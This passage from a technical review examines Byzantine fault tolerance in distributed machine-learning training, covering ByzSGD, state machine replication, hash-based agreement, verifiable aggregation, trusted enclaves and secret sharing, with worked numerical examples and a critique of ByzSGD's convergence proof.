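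Their argument for optimality starts with a result from robust statistics, for which they cite Rousseeuw's 1985 work: an aggregation rule breaks down when half of its inputs are false. The result applies to estimators that shift along with the data. A rule that always returned zero would never break down, but it would be useless. They then add that nobody can tell a slow machine from a silent one in an asynchronous network. For this they cite Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, who proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement in such a network if even one machine may crash. The count uses only the simpler fact about slow and silent machines. Each Byzantine machine requires one correct machine to balance its vote and another to make up for a correct reply that may not arrive in time, so at most a third can be Byzantine.

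This reasoning is sound for a machine that has to combine vectors and has no other information about them. Applying it to training is an analogy, because training also involves data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that their problem is easier than consensus, since training requires a good final model but not identical copies at every step. A limit from the theory of agreement therefore has to be proved separately for learning, and the 2020 paper does not contain such a proof.

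A simple but wasteful protocol can tolerate any number of Byzantine servers. Each worker computes a separate gradient for every server, at that server's own model, and sends it only to that server. Each correct server then trains as it would if only workers could be Byzantine, and never uses another server's model. A Byzantine server can waste the workers' time but cannot affect any other server's training. Under the usual conditions for worker-only resilience, every correct server therefore reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which is the form of convergence that ByzSGD's main theorem guarantees. However, the workers do more computation. With four servers, each worker computes four gradients per step.

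This protocol does not produce a common model. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the correct servers would probably end with quite different models, and the median of those models could be useless. A user would have to choose one server's model, and tests on fresh data might not detect a carefully falsified one. If a majority of servers held nearly identical copies, the user would not have to choose.

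The case for a lower bound on the number of servers is stronger if the servers must end with nearly the same model. The 1986 theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt concerns this kind of closeness, but its bound applies to the total number of participating machines. In distributed training, the workers also exchange messages with every server and could help expose equivocation. A proof of a lower bound on the number of servers would have to show that this help is not enough.

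### What each further Byzantine server costs

The formulas for workers and servers are almost the same in an asynchronous network, 3f_w + 1 and 3f_ps + 2, but the requirement for workers is much easier to meet because a team already uses many workers to speed up training. With 18 workers, it can prepare for up to five Byzantine workers in an asynchronous network, or eight in a synchronous one, without buying another machine or sending another message. However, preparing for more Byzantine workers reduces the noise that training can tolerate. The factor 2f_w/(n_w − f_w) in MDA's noise condition rises from 0.12 with one Byzantine worker to 0.77 with five.

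Ordinary training needs only one server. Extra replicas do not compute gradients or reduce noise, so they serve only to tolerate faults, and tolerating each additional Byzantine server requires three more replicas. Every replica also exchanges full-size vectors with all the workers. In an ordinary step of asynchronous ByzSGD, each server sends its model to n_w workers and each worker sends its gradient to n_ps servers, for a total of 2 · n_w · n_ps vectors. When the servers exchange models, they send another n_ps · (n_ps − 1) vectors.

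For 18 workers, the numbers of vectors are as follows, with f_ps taken from the 3f_ps + 1 rule:

| Servers | f_ps | Vectors in an ordinary step | Vectors in a step with a server exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 144 | 156 |
| 7 | 2 | 252 | 294 |
| 10 | 3 | 360 | 450 |

Tolerating each additional Byzantine server adds 108 vectors to an ordinary step. ByzSGD's extra server adds another 36, so the totals for f_ps = 1, 2 and 3 are 180, 288 and 396. Exchanges between servers add little traffic if they are rare. In their main experiments, El-Mhamdi and colleagues had the servers exchange models once every 333 steps, so even ten servers would send each other fewer than 100 vectors over those steps. In the *Garfield* program, the servers exchange models at every step, and this traffic grows with the square of n_ps.

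ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that El-Mhamdi and colleagues used in their tests, has 23.5 million parameters, so each vector takes up 89.8 MB. A training step with 18 workers moves about 3.2 GB with one server and about 32 GB with ten. Training need not become ten times slower, because each added server has its own network connection. Each server still sends and receives 18 vectors per step, while each worker sends and receives ten instead of one. If all connections are equally fast and the network between them has enough capacity, the servers' connections remain the bottleneck until there are more servers than workers.

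LiuBei's filters reduce the number of models that workers download, but each worker still sends its gradient to every server. If every worker accepts the first model it fetches, 18 workers exchange 90, 144 or 198 vectors with 4, 7 or 10 servers in an ordinary step. A worker may have to fetch up to f_ps + 1 models before it finds an acceptable one, which can raise the totals to 108, 180 and 252.

These higher totals equal what a synchronous system without filters would need if its workers combined models from 2f_ps + 1 servers. That system has only 3, 5 or 7 servers, so it sends fewer gradients. Even when every first model passes, the filters reduce traffic by only 17% to 21% compared with that system, and they require f_ps more machines. For f_ps = 3, each worker downloads one model instead of seven but uploads its gradient to ten servers instead of seven.

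## Making the server's computation exact and checkable

In state machine replication, the correct servers agree on every gradient before they use it, so their models stay identical. Other methods either let recipients check a server's work or prevent any single server from seeing the data, rather than relying on a vote on the result.

### One training step with identical replicas

Suppose four servers, A, B, C and D, hold the model 10, and D is Byzantine. The learning rate is 0.1. As in the earlier example, three correct workers send the gradients 0, 1 and 2 to every server, and a Byzantine worker equivocates, this time sending 0.5 to A and B and 1.5 to C.

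The servers first settle which version of each gradient to use. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) does this by reliable broadcast in DFL-C, where every machine both trains and aggregates. Each server tells the others which version it received, and a version needs reports from n_ps − f_ps servers, which is three in this example. A and B report 0.5, and C reports 1.5. Even if the faulty server D reports both, 1.5 gets only two reports. Two versions can never both pass, because any two groups of three servers out of four share at least two members, and at least one of those is correct and reports only one version. A further exchange of messages ensures that either all correct servers accept 0.5 or none do.

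The servers then vote on which workers' gradients to include. In an asynchronous network, this vote has to use random choices, and it finishes in a few rounds on average. Each server applies the same aggregation rule to the agreed set. If the set is 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, MDA outputs 0.5 on every correct server, and all their models become 9.95.

A worker accepts a model once f_ps + 1 servers, here two, confirm it. At least one of them is correct, so D cannot make the worker accept a false model.

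The spread Δ between correct servers is now zero after every step. Byzantine workers and servers can no longer make the correct machines diverge, and the proofs of resilience to Byzantine workers alone apply unchanged. In an asynchronous network, this requires 3f_ps + 1 servers, one fewer than ByzSGD requires.

Even when the servers agree on the gradients, some of those gradients may be false. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) points out that nobody can distinguish a correct client from a Byzantine one that follows the protocol but submits a false vector. No rule can therefore recover the exact average of the correct vectors. The servers still need a robust rule such as MDA, and the noise condition still applies.

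### Identical to the last bit

The aggregation rule must give the same output on every correct server that has the same gradients. Suppose the vote excludes the Byzantine worker, leaving the gradients 0, 1 and 2. With f_w = 1, MDA selects the closest pair, but 0 and 1 are as close as 1 and 2. One correct server might output 0.5 and another 1.5. Their models would then be 9.95 and 9.85, the same gap that the Byzantine worker created in the earlier example. The servers therefore need a fixed way to break ties, such as preferring the lowest worker number. If the rule uses random numbers, they also need a common seed.

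Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16, and subtracting 10^16 then gives 0. Subtracting 10^16 before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum among many cores and may add the parts in a different order each time. Boitier and colleagues tolerate the resulting differences. The servers can instead prevent them by fixing the order of addition or by converting the numbers to integers first, since integer sums do not depend on the order.

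Only the aggregation has to be reproducible. Gradients are inputs to it, so no other machine needs to recompute them. Replicating the servers therefore does not require workers to share data, and in DFL-C each machine trains on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues object that state machine replication requires several workers to use the same batch, which is a problem if the data are private, but this objection applies to schemes that check workers by repeating their computation.

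### Agreeing on hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a vector of any length into a short string, its hash. Finding two vectors with the same hash is practically impossible, so servers can agree on a gradient by agreeing on its hash.

If each of four servers forwarded every gradient from 18 workers to the other three servers, they would send 216 messages. For ResNet-50, these messages would total 19.4 GB if they carried the gradients themselves, but about 7 kB if they carried 32-byte hashes.

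Many recent systems use a blockchain, a ledger whose copies many machines keep identical by running an agreement protocol. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) records a 32-byte hash of each update on the blockchain and stores the gradients elsewhere. *AuditFL* (2026) keeps identifiers, scores and other small records on its ledger, but no models or updates.

The vectors still have to reach every server that aggregates them. A Byzantine worker could send the hash of its gradient vector but withhold the vector itself, leaving the servers committed to an input they do not have. To prevent this, a server should support a hash only if it already holds the vector. Any hash with 2f_ps + 1 supporters then has at least f_ps + 1 correct supporters, which can pass the vector on. *AuditFL* instead assumes a reliable storage network, and its coordinator leaves out any update it cannot fetch in time.

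Hashes also reduce the traffic to workers, because a worker can download the model from one server and only its hash from others. With 18 workers and four servers, the workers send 72 gradients and download 18 models, a total of 90 vectors, if no server has to fetch a missing gradient. With the same machines, ByzSGD needs 144 vectors, and LiuBei needs 90 if every model passes its filters on the first attempt.

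### Does agreement cost too much?

The ByzSGD and LiuBei papers both reject state machine replication because of its overhead. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that it needs several rounds of communication per training step, and that at the size of today's models this could cancel the benefit of distributing the work.

Sending whole models through the agreement protocol can be slow. Li and colleagues tested DFL-C with 4 to 13 machines. Agreement took tens of milliseconds for updates the size of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, but seconds to tens of seconds for ResNet-sized ones. They call this minimal compared with the training time. That is fair for their Raspberry Pi computers, which trained for one to four hours per round, but a round on GPUs took only 3 to 10 seconds, so agreement could take longer than training.

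Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, measured an even larger overhead over a wide-area network. With a 13.1 MB model, a round in which the servers agreed on all the raw client updates took 142 seconds, 14 times as long as with a single server. With a 0.9 MB model, it took 9 times as long. Moving data probably took much of this time. The team selected at most 50 clients per round, and 50 updates of 13.1 MB total 655 MB, which takes 26 seconds to send once over one of their 200 Mbit/s connections.

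Reported overheads are much lower for systems that keep models out of the ledger. *FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports overheads of 21.3% for blockchain transactions and 3.4% for data transfer over a wide-area network. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) puts the total cost of a round with 10,000 contributors at roughly $2 to $5, most of it for the committee of machines that aggregates the updates. Blockchain fees make up about 3 cents of that total.

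These low figures are not conclusive, because a vote is only as reliable as the voters' checks. FWeb3's blockchain mainly records commitments and pays participants, so its overhead does not include having several servers recompute every aggregate. In *LiFeChain* (2025), a primary server aggregates the clients' models and sends the other servers a block containing the result's hash, which more than two thirds of them must vote to accept. The hash lets everyone confirm that they have the same model, but a server also needs the clients' models to check the aggregation. Committee members in *LiteChain* (2025) receive both the aggregated model and its hash, and they test the model's quality, but this test could miss a carefully falsified model.

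The objection therefore applies strongly to sending whole vectors through an agreement protocol, but much less to agreeing on hashes. ByzSGD also sends every gradient to every server, so hash agreement mostly adds delay. On Wu and colleagues' network, a round trip between machines took 32 milliseconds, so five would add 0.16 seconds to a step. That hardly matters in a federated round of several minutes. It matters more if a step takes a fraction of a second, although delays within a data centre are also much shorter.

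Public blockchains are too slow for frequent training steps. Yan and colleagues report that Ethereum takes about 12 seconds to produce a block, so 10,000 steps with one block each would take at least 33 hours.

### Snooping, altering and stopping

Voting assumes that most servers are correct. Comparing it with methods that rely less on a majority is easier with three goals kept separate: a correct result, continued service and privacy. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, make this distinction because papers on federated learning use "Byzantine" for quite different attackers. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn the clients' data from what it receives. A Byzantine server may also alter the result or stop responding, which privacy protection does not necessarily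 prevent.

### Signed gradients

The simplest check is to repeat the computation. Each worker signs its gradient and the step number, and the server publishes the signed gradients with the new model. Anyone can then verify the signatures, apply the aggregation rule and compare the result with the server's. Even if the server colludes with Byzantine workers, it cannot forge a correct worker's gradient or miscalculate the aggregate without being detected.

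A Byzantine server can still leave gradients out. Suppose there are 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. Because the Byzantine workers may stay silent, the verifiers can require only 12 gradients. The server can discard eight correct gradients and publish the remaining four with the eight Byzantine ones. All the signatures are valid and the calculation is right, but two thirds of the inputs come from Byzantine workers. To keep a correct majority among n_w − f_w gradients, the system needs n_w ≥ 3f_w + 1, even in a synchronous network. With 20 workers, it can tolerate six Byzantine ones instead of nine.

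The server can also give different workers different results, each correctly computed from a different set of gradients. The workers have to compare hashes with one another, or read them from a common ledger, to make sure they all use the same model.

Repeating the computation takes a lot of traffic. If 18 workers each upload a gradient and download the other 17, they exchange 324 vectors per step, compared with 36 with a trusted server and 360 in an ordinary ByzSGD step with ten servers. Everyone who checks the result also sees every gradient, so the method offers no privacy. Training also stops if the server stops.

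### Proofs of correct aggregation

Cryptography can shorten the check. A homomorphic hash function lets anyone compute the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts. Exponentiation has this property, since 2^3 · 2^4 = 2^(3+4). If each client publishes the hash of its update, the others can check the server's sum without seeing the updates, by multiplying the hashes and comparing the product with the hash of that sum.

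Publishing the hashes before the server replies also prevents a client that colludes with the server from adjusting its report to cover up a false sum, which is possible in EIFL. The client cannot change its update after publishing its hash, but it can still choose a false update at the start, as any Byzantine worker can.

This check works for sums, but Krum, the median and MDA also compare vectors. Comparing hidden vectors can require a great deal of communication. With two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters, *PRoVeFL* reports 0.005 GB of communication for a check on the length of each update, regardless of the number of clients. Krum needs over 26 GB for 200 clients, because it compares every pair of updates. At four bytes per parameter, the 200 updates would take up 0.08 GB. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is right without revealing its inputs, can cover more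 than sums. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) cites a decentralised system that uses them to validate both updates and aggregation, and describes the computation required as substantial.

Del Pozzo and colleagues combine proofs with replication. Each client hides its update behind a random mask and sends it to one server, its coordinator, along with a small encrypted share of the mask for every server. The coordinator adds up the masked updates of its group, and the servers together remove the sum of the masks and then combine the groups' results. A server's new model counts only if n_ps − f_ps servers have checked the proofs and signed it. These signatures form a certificate, which is all a client needs to verify.

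The servers do not have to agree on one set of inputs, so they may obtain different models, each with a valid certificate. Comparing their models would therefore not expose a false one. A client also sends its full-size update once instead of once per server. However, the protocol needs more than 3f_ps servers, computes a plain average, and assumes that clients may crash or snoop but never send false updates. It therefore tolerates Byzantine servers but not Byzantine workers.

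### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner cannot read the data inside it or change the program, and a client can verify remotely which program is running, so a Byzantine owner cannot simply replace MDA with another rule. Any aggregation rule can run in an enclave at close to normal speed.

The owner still controls what enters and leaves the enclave. Wu and colleagues simulated an owner who withheld the updates of clients that had pictures of trucks. Accuracy on trucks fell to 12.5% with a single enclave, but was 84.0% with DIST-FL, their replicated design.

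The owner can also restore an earlier state of the enclave and run the aggregation again. This breaks privacy even though nobody can look inside the enclave. Suppose three clients send 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1. The owner rolls the enclave back, withholds the last update and obtains an average of 0.5. The withheld update must be 3 · 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 2.

DIST-FL prevents both attacks by using 2f_ps + 1 servers with enclaves. One server leads each round and tells the others which updates it has, and they send it any that are missing. It may aggregate only after f_ps + 1 servers have confirmed, which guarantees that at least one of them is correct. The servers then record the result in a shared append-only ledger, so an owner cannot replace it by running the round again. They agree only on the aggregate, because the enclave already guarantees that the leader computed it properly. DIST-FL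 took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 for a single enclave.

The design requires trust in the chip maker and assumes that nobody has broken into the enclaves. Wu and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. They also don't guarantee continued service, arguing that servers usually have no incentive to hinder training, but an adversary that wants to spoil the training does.

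### Secret sharing between servers

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that are useless on their own. In DSFL, a client with the update w draws random noise ζ and sends w + ζ to one server and w − ζ to the other. If w is 1 and ζ is 15, the servers receive 16 and −14, which average to 1. Each server adds up its shares from many clients, and combining the two sums gives the global model.

Herath and colleagues designed DSFL to repair LSFL, an earlier two-server scheme. In LSFL, one server sends the other a list of differences between each client's share and the average model. If a single client reveals its share to the server that receives the list, that server can work out every client's update. DSFL sends only distances for groups of clients. The paper's abstract says that this removes the need to assume that the servers do not collude, but its security theorem still makes that assumption.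 Two colluding servers could recover each client's update by adding their shares of it.

DSFL protects against servers that snoop but not against servers that alter results. If the server that received −14 reports −12 instead, the update becomes 2, and the protocol doesn't detect the change. The server that publishes the global model could also replace it entirely. The experiments include up to 30% Byzantine clients, but both servers always follow the protocol. This limited protection takes few resources. With ten clients, a round takes 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB, compared with 22.4 milliseconds and 512 KB for ordinary federated averaging.

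*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses more than two servers and aims to tolerate a malicious minority of them colluding with a malicious majority of the clients. Each client reduces its gradient to a list of plus and minus signs, splits the list into one share per server, and publishes a homomorphic hash of the list.

The servers measure how similar the clients' lists are without seeing them. For lists of d signs that differ in p places, the inner product is d − 2p, so two lists of four signs that differ once have an inner product of 2. The servers can compute the differences on the shares. They then sort the clients into clusters and return to each cluster the sum of its members' updates. MUDGUARD does not identify which cluster is honest, so it does not need a correct majority among clients. It also does not produce a single global model, and a malicious cluster trains its own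 model.

Each client multiplies the published hashes of its cluster and compares the product with the hash of the sum it received. This exposes a server that altered the sum or mixed two clusters. The check does not show that the clustering was right, so clients rely on the correct majority of servers for that. If the check fails, the client rejects the result and aborts, so false results can interrupt training.

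Compared with plain federated learning, protecting against both altered results and snooping doubles the time for a ResNet-18 round from 24 to 48 seconds and increases traffic nearly eightfold, from 758 MB to 5,909 MB.

A system can also use different machines to protect privacy and correctness. *DP2Guard* (2025) keeps updates private with two curious servers that do not collude, and ensures correct results with a blockchain in which more than two thirds of the members are honest.

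### Is replication needed for a correct result?

The methods differ in which of the three goals they meet:

| Method | Correct result | Continued service | Private updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine replication, 3f_ps + 1 servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed gradients, one server | Yes, for the gradients included | No | No |
| Del Pozzo and colleagues, more than 3f_ps servers | Yes, if no client sends false updates | Yes | Yes |
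| DIST-FL, 2f_ps + 1 enclaves | Yes, if the enclaves hold | Not guaranteed | Yes, if the enclaves hold |
| DSFL, two servers | No | No | Yes, if the servers do not collude |
| MUDGUARD, more than two servers | Yes, or the client aborts | Not guaranteed | Yes, if most servers are correct |

With signed gradients, a correct result does not require a replicated server. If workers accept only models that pass the check, a Byzantine server can stop the training but cannot corrupt it through a false calculation. The workers still have to agree on which set of gradients counts. They can do this by exchanging hashes, without additional machines, because n_w ≥ 3f_w + 1 also allows agreement in an asynchronous network.

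Even with proofs, the system needs more than one server to keep running, because a server may stop responding. If workers can check every result, f_ps + 1 servers are enough, since at least one is correct and the workers can ignore the others. Tolerating three Byzantine servers would then take four servers, instead of the ten that voting requires in an asynchronous network. The workers hold the last accepted model, so any of the four can continue from it.

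## Letting the replicas differ slightly: ByzSGD

Correct servers do not need identical models for training to work. SGD already runs on gradients with random errors, and a small difference between two models changes the gradient only slightly. In the earlier example, the gradient rises by 5 for each unit increase in the parameter, so two models that are 0.01 apart have gradients only 0.05 apart. By comparison, the correct workers' mini-batches alone produced gradients as different as 0 and 2.

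El-Mhamdi and colleagues built ByzSGD on this tolerance, and it is why they call the task easier than consensus, which requires agreement on exactly one value. They also note that slightly different copies have been useful elsewhere, for example in elastic averaging, a 2015 method in which each worker trains its own model and a weak pull towards a common average keeps the models close.

### Approximate agreement

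The idea of settling for nearly equal values comes from distributed computing. In 1986, Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and three colleagues published a study of approximate agreement. Each correct machine starts with a number and outputs a number. The correct machines' outputs must lie within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of the correct machines' starting numbers. Without the second requirement, every machine could satisfy the first by outputting zero.

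A deterministic protocol can reach approximate agreement, but not exact agreement, in an asynchronous network with faulty machines. The machines send one another their numbers, discard the extremes, combine the rest and repeat. If each round halves the gap between the correct machines' numbers, ten rounds reduce a gap of 1 to less than 0.001.

During training, however, every gradient step can push the replicas apart again, so the exchanges between servers have to remove drift at least as fast as the steps add it.

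Because a model is a vector, "within the correct range" can mean more than one thing. Suppose three correct models are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (1, 1) lies within the correct range in each coordinate, but outside the triangle that the three models form. In 2015, Mendes, Herlihy, Vaidya and Garg studied the stricter requirement that every output lie inside the triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In an asynchronous network, meeting this requirement for vectors with d coordinates takes at least (d + 2)f + 1 machines, where f is the number of Byzantine machines to tolerate. The model that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use in most of their experiments has 1,756,426 parameters, so tolerating one Byzantine server would take at least 1,756,429 servers.

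ByzSGD only keeps each coordinate within the range of the correct models' values, so the loss at (1, 1) could be high even if it is low at the three correct models. This weakness matters less when the correct models are close together, because every point within those ranges is then close to all of them.

### The algorithm

El Mhamdi and colleagues first applied this approach to training with Byzantine servers and workers in an algorithm called GuanYu, which they posted in May 2019. They renamed it ByzSGD in the June 2020 version and presented it that August at the Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2020).

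Before training, the correct servers generate the same starting model from a shared random seed. They also calculate T, the number of steps between exchanges. Step t then runs as follows:

1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Every worker waits for the first q_ps models and takes their coordinate-wise median.
3. The worker computes a gradient at this median on its own mini-batch and sends the gradient to every server.
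4. Every server waits for the first q_w gradients, combines them by MDA and updates its model.
5. If t is a multiple of T, every server also sends its updated model to the other servers. It waits until it has q_ps models, including its own, and replaces its model with their median.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the period between exchanges the scatter phase, because the models on correct servers may move apart while the servers work separately. They call the exchange in line 5 the gather phase.

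Lines 1 to 4 take two rounds of communication, the same as ordinary training with one server. The gather phase adds a third round, but only once every T steps, and T is 333 in the main experiments.

Under the quorum limits given earlier, q_ps has to be 4 if one of the five servers is Byzantine. If five of the 18 workers are Byzantine, q_w can be 11, 12 or 13. A larger worker quorum gives MDA more gradients to average but makes the server wait longer.

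Servers use a gradient only for the step in which the worker computed it. With 18 workers and q_w = 13, each server therefore discards five gradients per step even if nobody is attacking.

### Why the servers do not use MDA on models

MDA suits gradients because averaging cancels noise. It is less suitable for bringing models together, because its output can lie outside the correct range.

Suppose four correct servers hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a fifth is Byzantine. Each server at 0 receives the other 0, one of the 1s and a false value of −0.9. The three values closest together are −0.9, 0 and 0, so MDA outputs −0.3. Each server at 1 receives the other 1, one of the 0s and a false value of 1.9, so MDA outputs 1.3. The gap between the correct servers has grown from 1 to 1.6.

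The median cannot widen the gap in this way, because it stays within the range of the correct values. MDA can also work with more machines. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) studies averaging agreement, in which the outputs must be close to one another and to the average of the correct inputs. Its MDA-based method needs at least 6f + 1 machines to tolerate f Byzantine ones, or seven to tolerate one.

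### How far one step can separate two servers

During the scatter phase, a bound on MDA protects against Byzantine workers. If D is the largest distance between any two correct gradients, the MDA outputs at two correct servers differ by at most 3D.

Each server receives at least q_w − f_w correct gradients, and any group of that many correct gradients has a diameter of at most D. MDA picks the group of that size with the smallest diameter, so the diameter of its group is also at most D. The group has more than f_w members, so at least one is correct. Every other member lies within D of that correct gradient, and so does the group's average, which is the server's output. For any two servers, each output is therefore within D of a correct gradient, and those two gradients are within D of each other, so the outputs are at most 3D apart.

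This bound is loose if only a few workers are Byzantine. Suppose every server waits for n_w − f_w gradients. Its MDA group then shares all but f_w members with a group of correct gradients, and the correct groups at two servers also differ in at most f_w members. Comparing averages, as in the earlier bound on MDA's error, limits the difference between the outputs to

5f_w / (n_w − 2f_w) · D

With 18 workers, one of them Byzantine, this bound is about 0.31D, roughly a tenth of the original 3D. With five Byzantine workers, it is 3.1D, slightly worse than the original.

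D is at most l · Δ plus a term for sampling noise, where Δ is the drift between the correct servers and l is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues bound the noise term by 2(n_w − f_w)σ′, where σ′ is an upper bound on the average distance between a worker's gradient and the true gradient at that worker's model. They get the factor n_w − f_w by replacing the largest worker error with the sum of all the workers' errors, so this bound is also loose.

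### How long the servers can work separately

The limit on T follows from adding up the drift over several steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suppose that the correct models never differ by more than some distance K. The correct gradients then differ by at most l · K, and each step moves two servers apart by at most 3 · η₁ · l · K, where η₁ is the first and largest learning rate. After T steps the distance is at most 3 · η₁ · l · K · T. To keep this within K, the servers must exchange models after no more than

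T ≤ 1 / (3 · η₁ · l)

steps. K cancels out, so the limit depends only on the learning rate and the Lipschitz constant. A value of 333 corresponds to η₁ · l ≈ 0.001, for example a learning rate of 0.001 with l = 1.

The argument has a serious gap because it leaves out sampling noise. The derivation bounds the distance between two workers' gradients by l times the distance between their models. This bound is zero when the models are the same, but the workers generally still compute different gradients because they use different mini-batches. If the bound were right, servers that started with the same model would never drift apart. In the earlier example, however, a Byzantine worker exploited sampling noise to separate two such servers by 0.1 in a single step.

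The derivation also assumes what it needs to prove. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that frequent exchanges enforce the bound K. But the calculation starts each scatter phase with identical models, while an exchange leaves some distance between them. If two servers are already K apart after an exchange, any further drift apart would exceed the bound.

A modified argument supports a weaker interpretation of the limit. In a model with one parameter, if N is the largest distance that noise alone can create between correct gradients, their total spread is at most N + l · Δ. One step increases Δ by at most 3η₁ times this spread, so the bound on the spread grows by a factor of at most 1 + 3η₁l per step. Over T = 1/(3η₁l) steps, it grows by a factor of less than e, about 2.72.

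The limit therefore keeps the spread of correct gradients from growing more than 2.72-fold during a scatter phase, although it does not keep the drift below a fixed distance. If the noise is small enough that MDA would still work with nearly three times the spread, the servers can safely work separately for the whole phase. The next exchange has to undo the growth, or the following scatter phase will start from a larger spread.

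Using the limit also requires an estimate of l, which nobody knows exactly for a neural network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that l may be arbitrarily high, but a high l makes T short. In the example with l = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is two thirds of a step, so even an exchange after every step would be too rare. Raising the learning rate to train faster lowers the limit further. On a loss with constant curvature l, gradient descent without noise reaches the minimum in one step if the learning rate is 1/l, but the limit is then only a third of a step. ByzSGD's rule allows T ≥ 1 only if the learning rate is at most 1/(3l).

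### When the median closes the gap

Take the same five servers, with correct models at 0, 0, 1 and 1 and a quorum of four. What an exchange achieves depends on which models arrive first:

| | Models at a server that held 0 | New model | Models at a server that held 1 | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable delivery | −10, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable delivery | −10, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

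The Byzantine server sends the same false values in both cases. The cases differ only in that the servers at 0 receive values from just one of the two servers at 1 in the first case and from both in the second.

The contraction proof described earlier relies on favourable patterns like this one. Since every pattern has probability at least ρ, an exchange reduces the expected range of each coordinate to at most 1 − ρ/4 of its previous size.

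The favourable pattern may differ from one coordinate to the next, so the proof defines Δ as the sum of the ranges of all d coordinates. Each range shrinks on average, so the sum does too. The straight-line distance between the two most distant models need not shrink, even on average, but it never exceeds Δ, so it goes to zero if Δ does.

Combining contraction with drift gives the central inequality of the proof:

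E[Δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + 3d · η_t · l − ρ/4) · Δ_t + 6d · η_t · (n_w − f_w) · σ′

The term −ρ/4 comes from the exchange. The two terms with η_t come from the gradient step, where existing drift causes more drift and noise adds to it. Both terms shrink with the learning rate, but the contraction from the exchange does not, so Δ goes to zero if the learning rate does.

Suppose, for example, that each step adds 0.1 to the gap between servers and that an exchange after every step halves it. With a constant learning rate, the gap settles at 0.2 before each exchange and 0.1 after it, so the servers stay apart. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value, both numbers do too.

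The inequality describes servers that exchange models after every step, although the algorithm lets them wait T steps. This can be repaired for any fixed T. Once the learning rate is small enough, the growth over a whole scatter phase also becomes negligible, and the contraction from each exchange outweighs it. The repair does not use the limit 1/(3η₁l).

"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. The factor in front of Δ_t falls below 1 only when η_t < ρ/(12 · d · l). With five servers, ρ is at most 1/256. For the network with 1.76 million parameters, a starting value of η₁ · l = 0.001 and a learning rate that falls as 1/t, the factor takes about 5.4 million steps to fall below 1. The longest training curves in the paper cover about 1,400 steps. The gap between servers may start shrinking much sooner in practice, since the proof uses crude bounds, but the theorem gives no guarantee about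 the gap during a run of ordinary length.

### Who decides which models arrive first

The proof of ByzSGD assumes that every delivery pattern has a positive probability, which is a much stronger assumption than asynchrony. This contradicts El-Mhamdi and colleagues' description of ByzSGD as working "without making any assumptions on node relative speeds and communication delays".

In the usual analysis of asynchronous protocols, the adversary chooses the message delays. Such an adversary could produce the unfavourable pattern at every exchange and keep the gap at 1 forever. ByzSGD's adversary cannot delay messages between correct machines, but a real attacker who controls a router or can overload selected connections could. The four server attacks that El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested change the values in a model, not the order in which messages arrive.

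An unfavourable pattern can also arise without an attack on the network. Suppose the two servers at 0 are in one data centre and the two at 1 are in another. Each server receives its neighbour's model first, then a model from one of the two distant servers. The Byzantine server does not have to wait for gradients, so it can send its false models early enough to complete every quorum, which produces the unfavourable pattern. The servers may also have become divided because those in each data centre filled their quorums with gradients from nearby workers. Delays vary, so the other distant server's model would sometimes arrive in time, but perhaps only rarely.

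With five servers, a better aggregation rule would not remove the problem. Suppose the Byzantine server sends 0 to the servers at 0 and 1 to the servers at 1. Under the unfavourable pattern, a server at 0 has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. The 1 could be false and every correct model could be 0, so a rule that always stays within the correct range has to output 0. A server at 1 has 0, 1, 1 and 1, and likewise has to output 1. No such rule can guarantee any contraction from a single exchange of this kind.

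Adding one more server changes this, provided the servers also use a different rule. With six servers, one of them Byzantine, each can wait for five models. In each coordinate, it discards the highest and lowest values and takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest of the remaining three. Any two correct servers receive at least three of the same correct models. In each coordinate, the middle of these three values lies within the remaining range at both servers. Each midpoint is therefore at most halfway from this shared value to either end of the range of correct values, so the two midpoints differ by at most half of that range.

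This guarantees that every exchange at least halves the range of every coordinate, whatever the order of delivery. It is a version of the method of Dolev and colleagues, which needs 5f + 1 machines in an asynchronous network. The median does not guarantee this, even with six servers. If the correct models are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, a server at 0 can receive −10, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and stay at 0, while a server at 1 receives 0, 1, 1, 1 and 10 and stays at 1.

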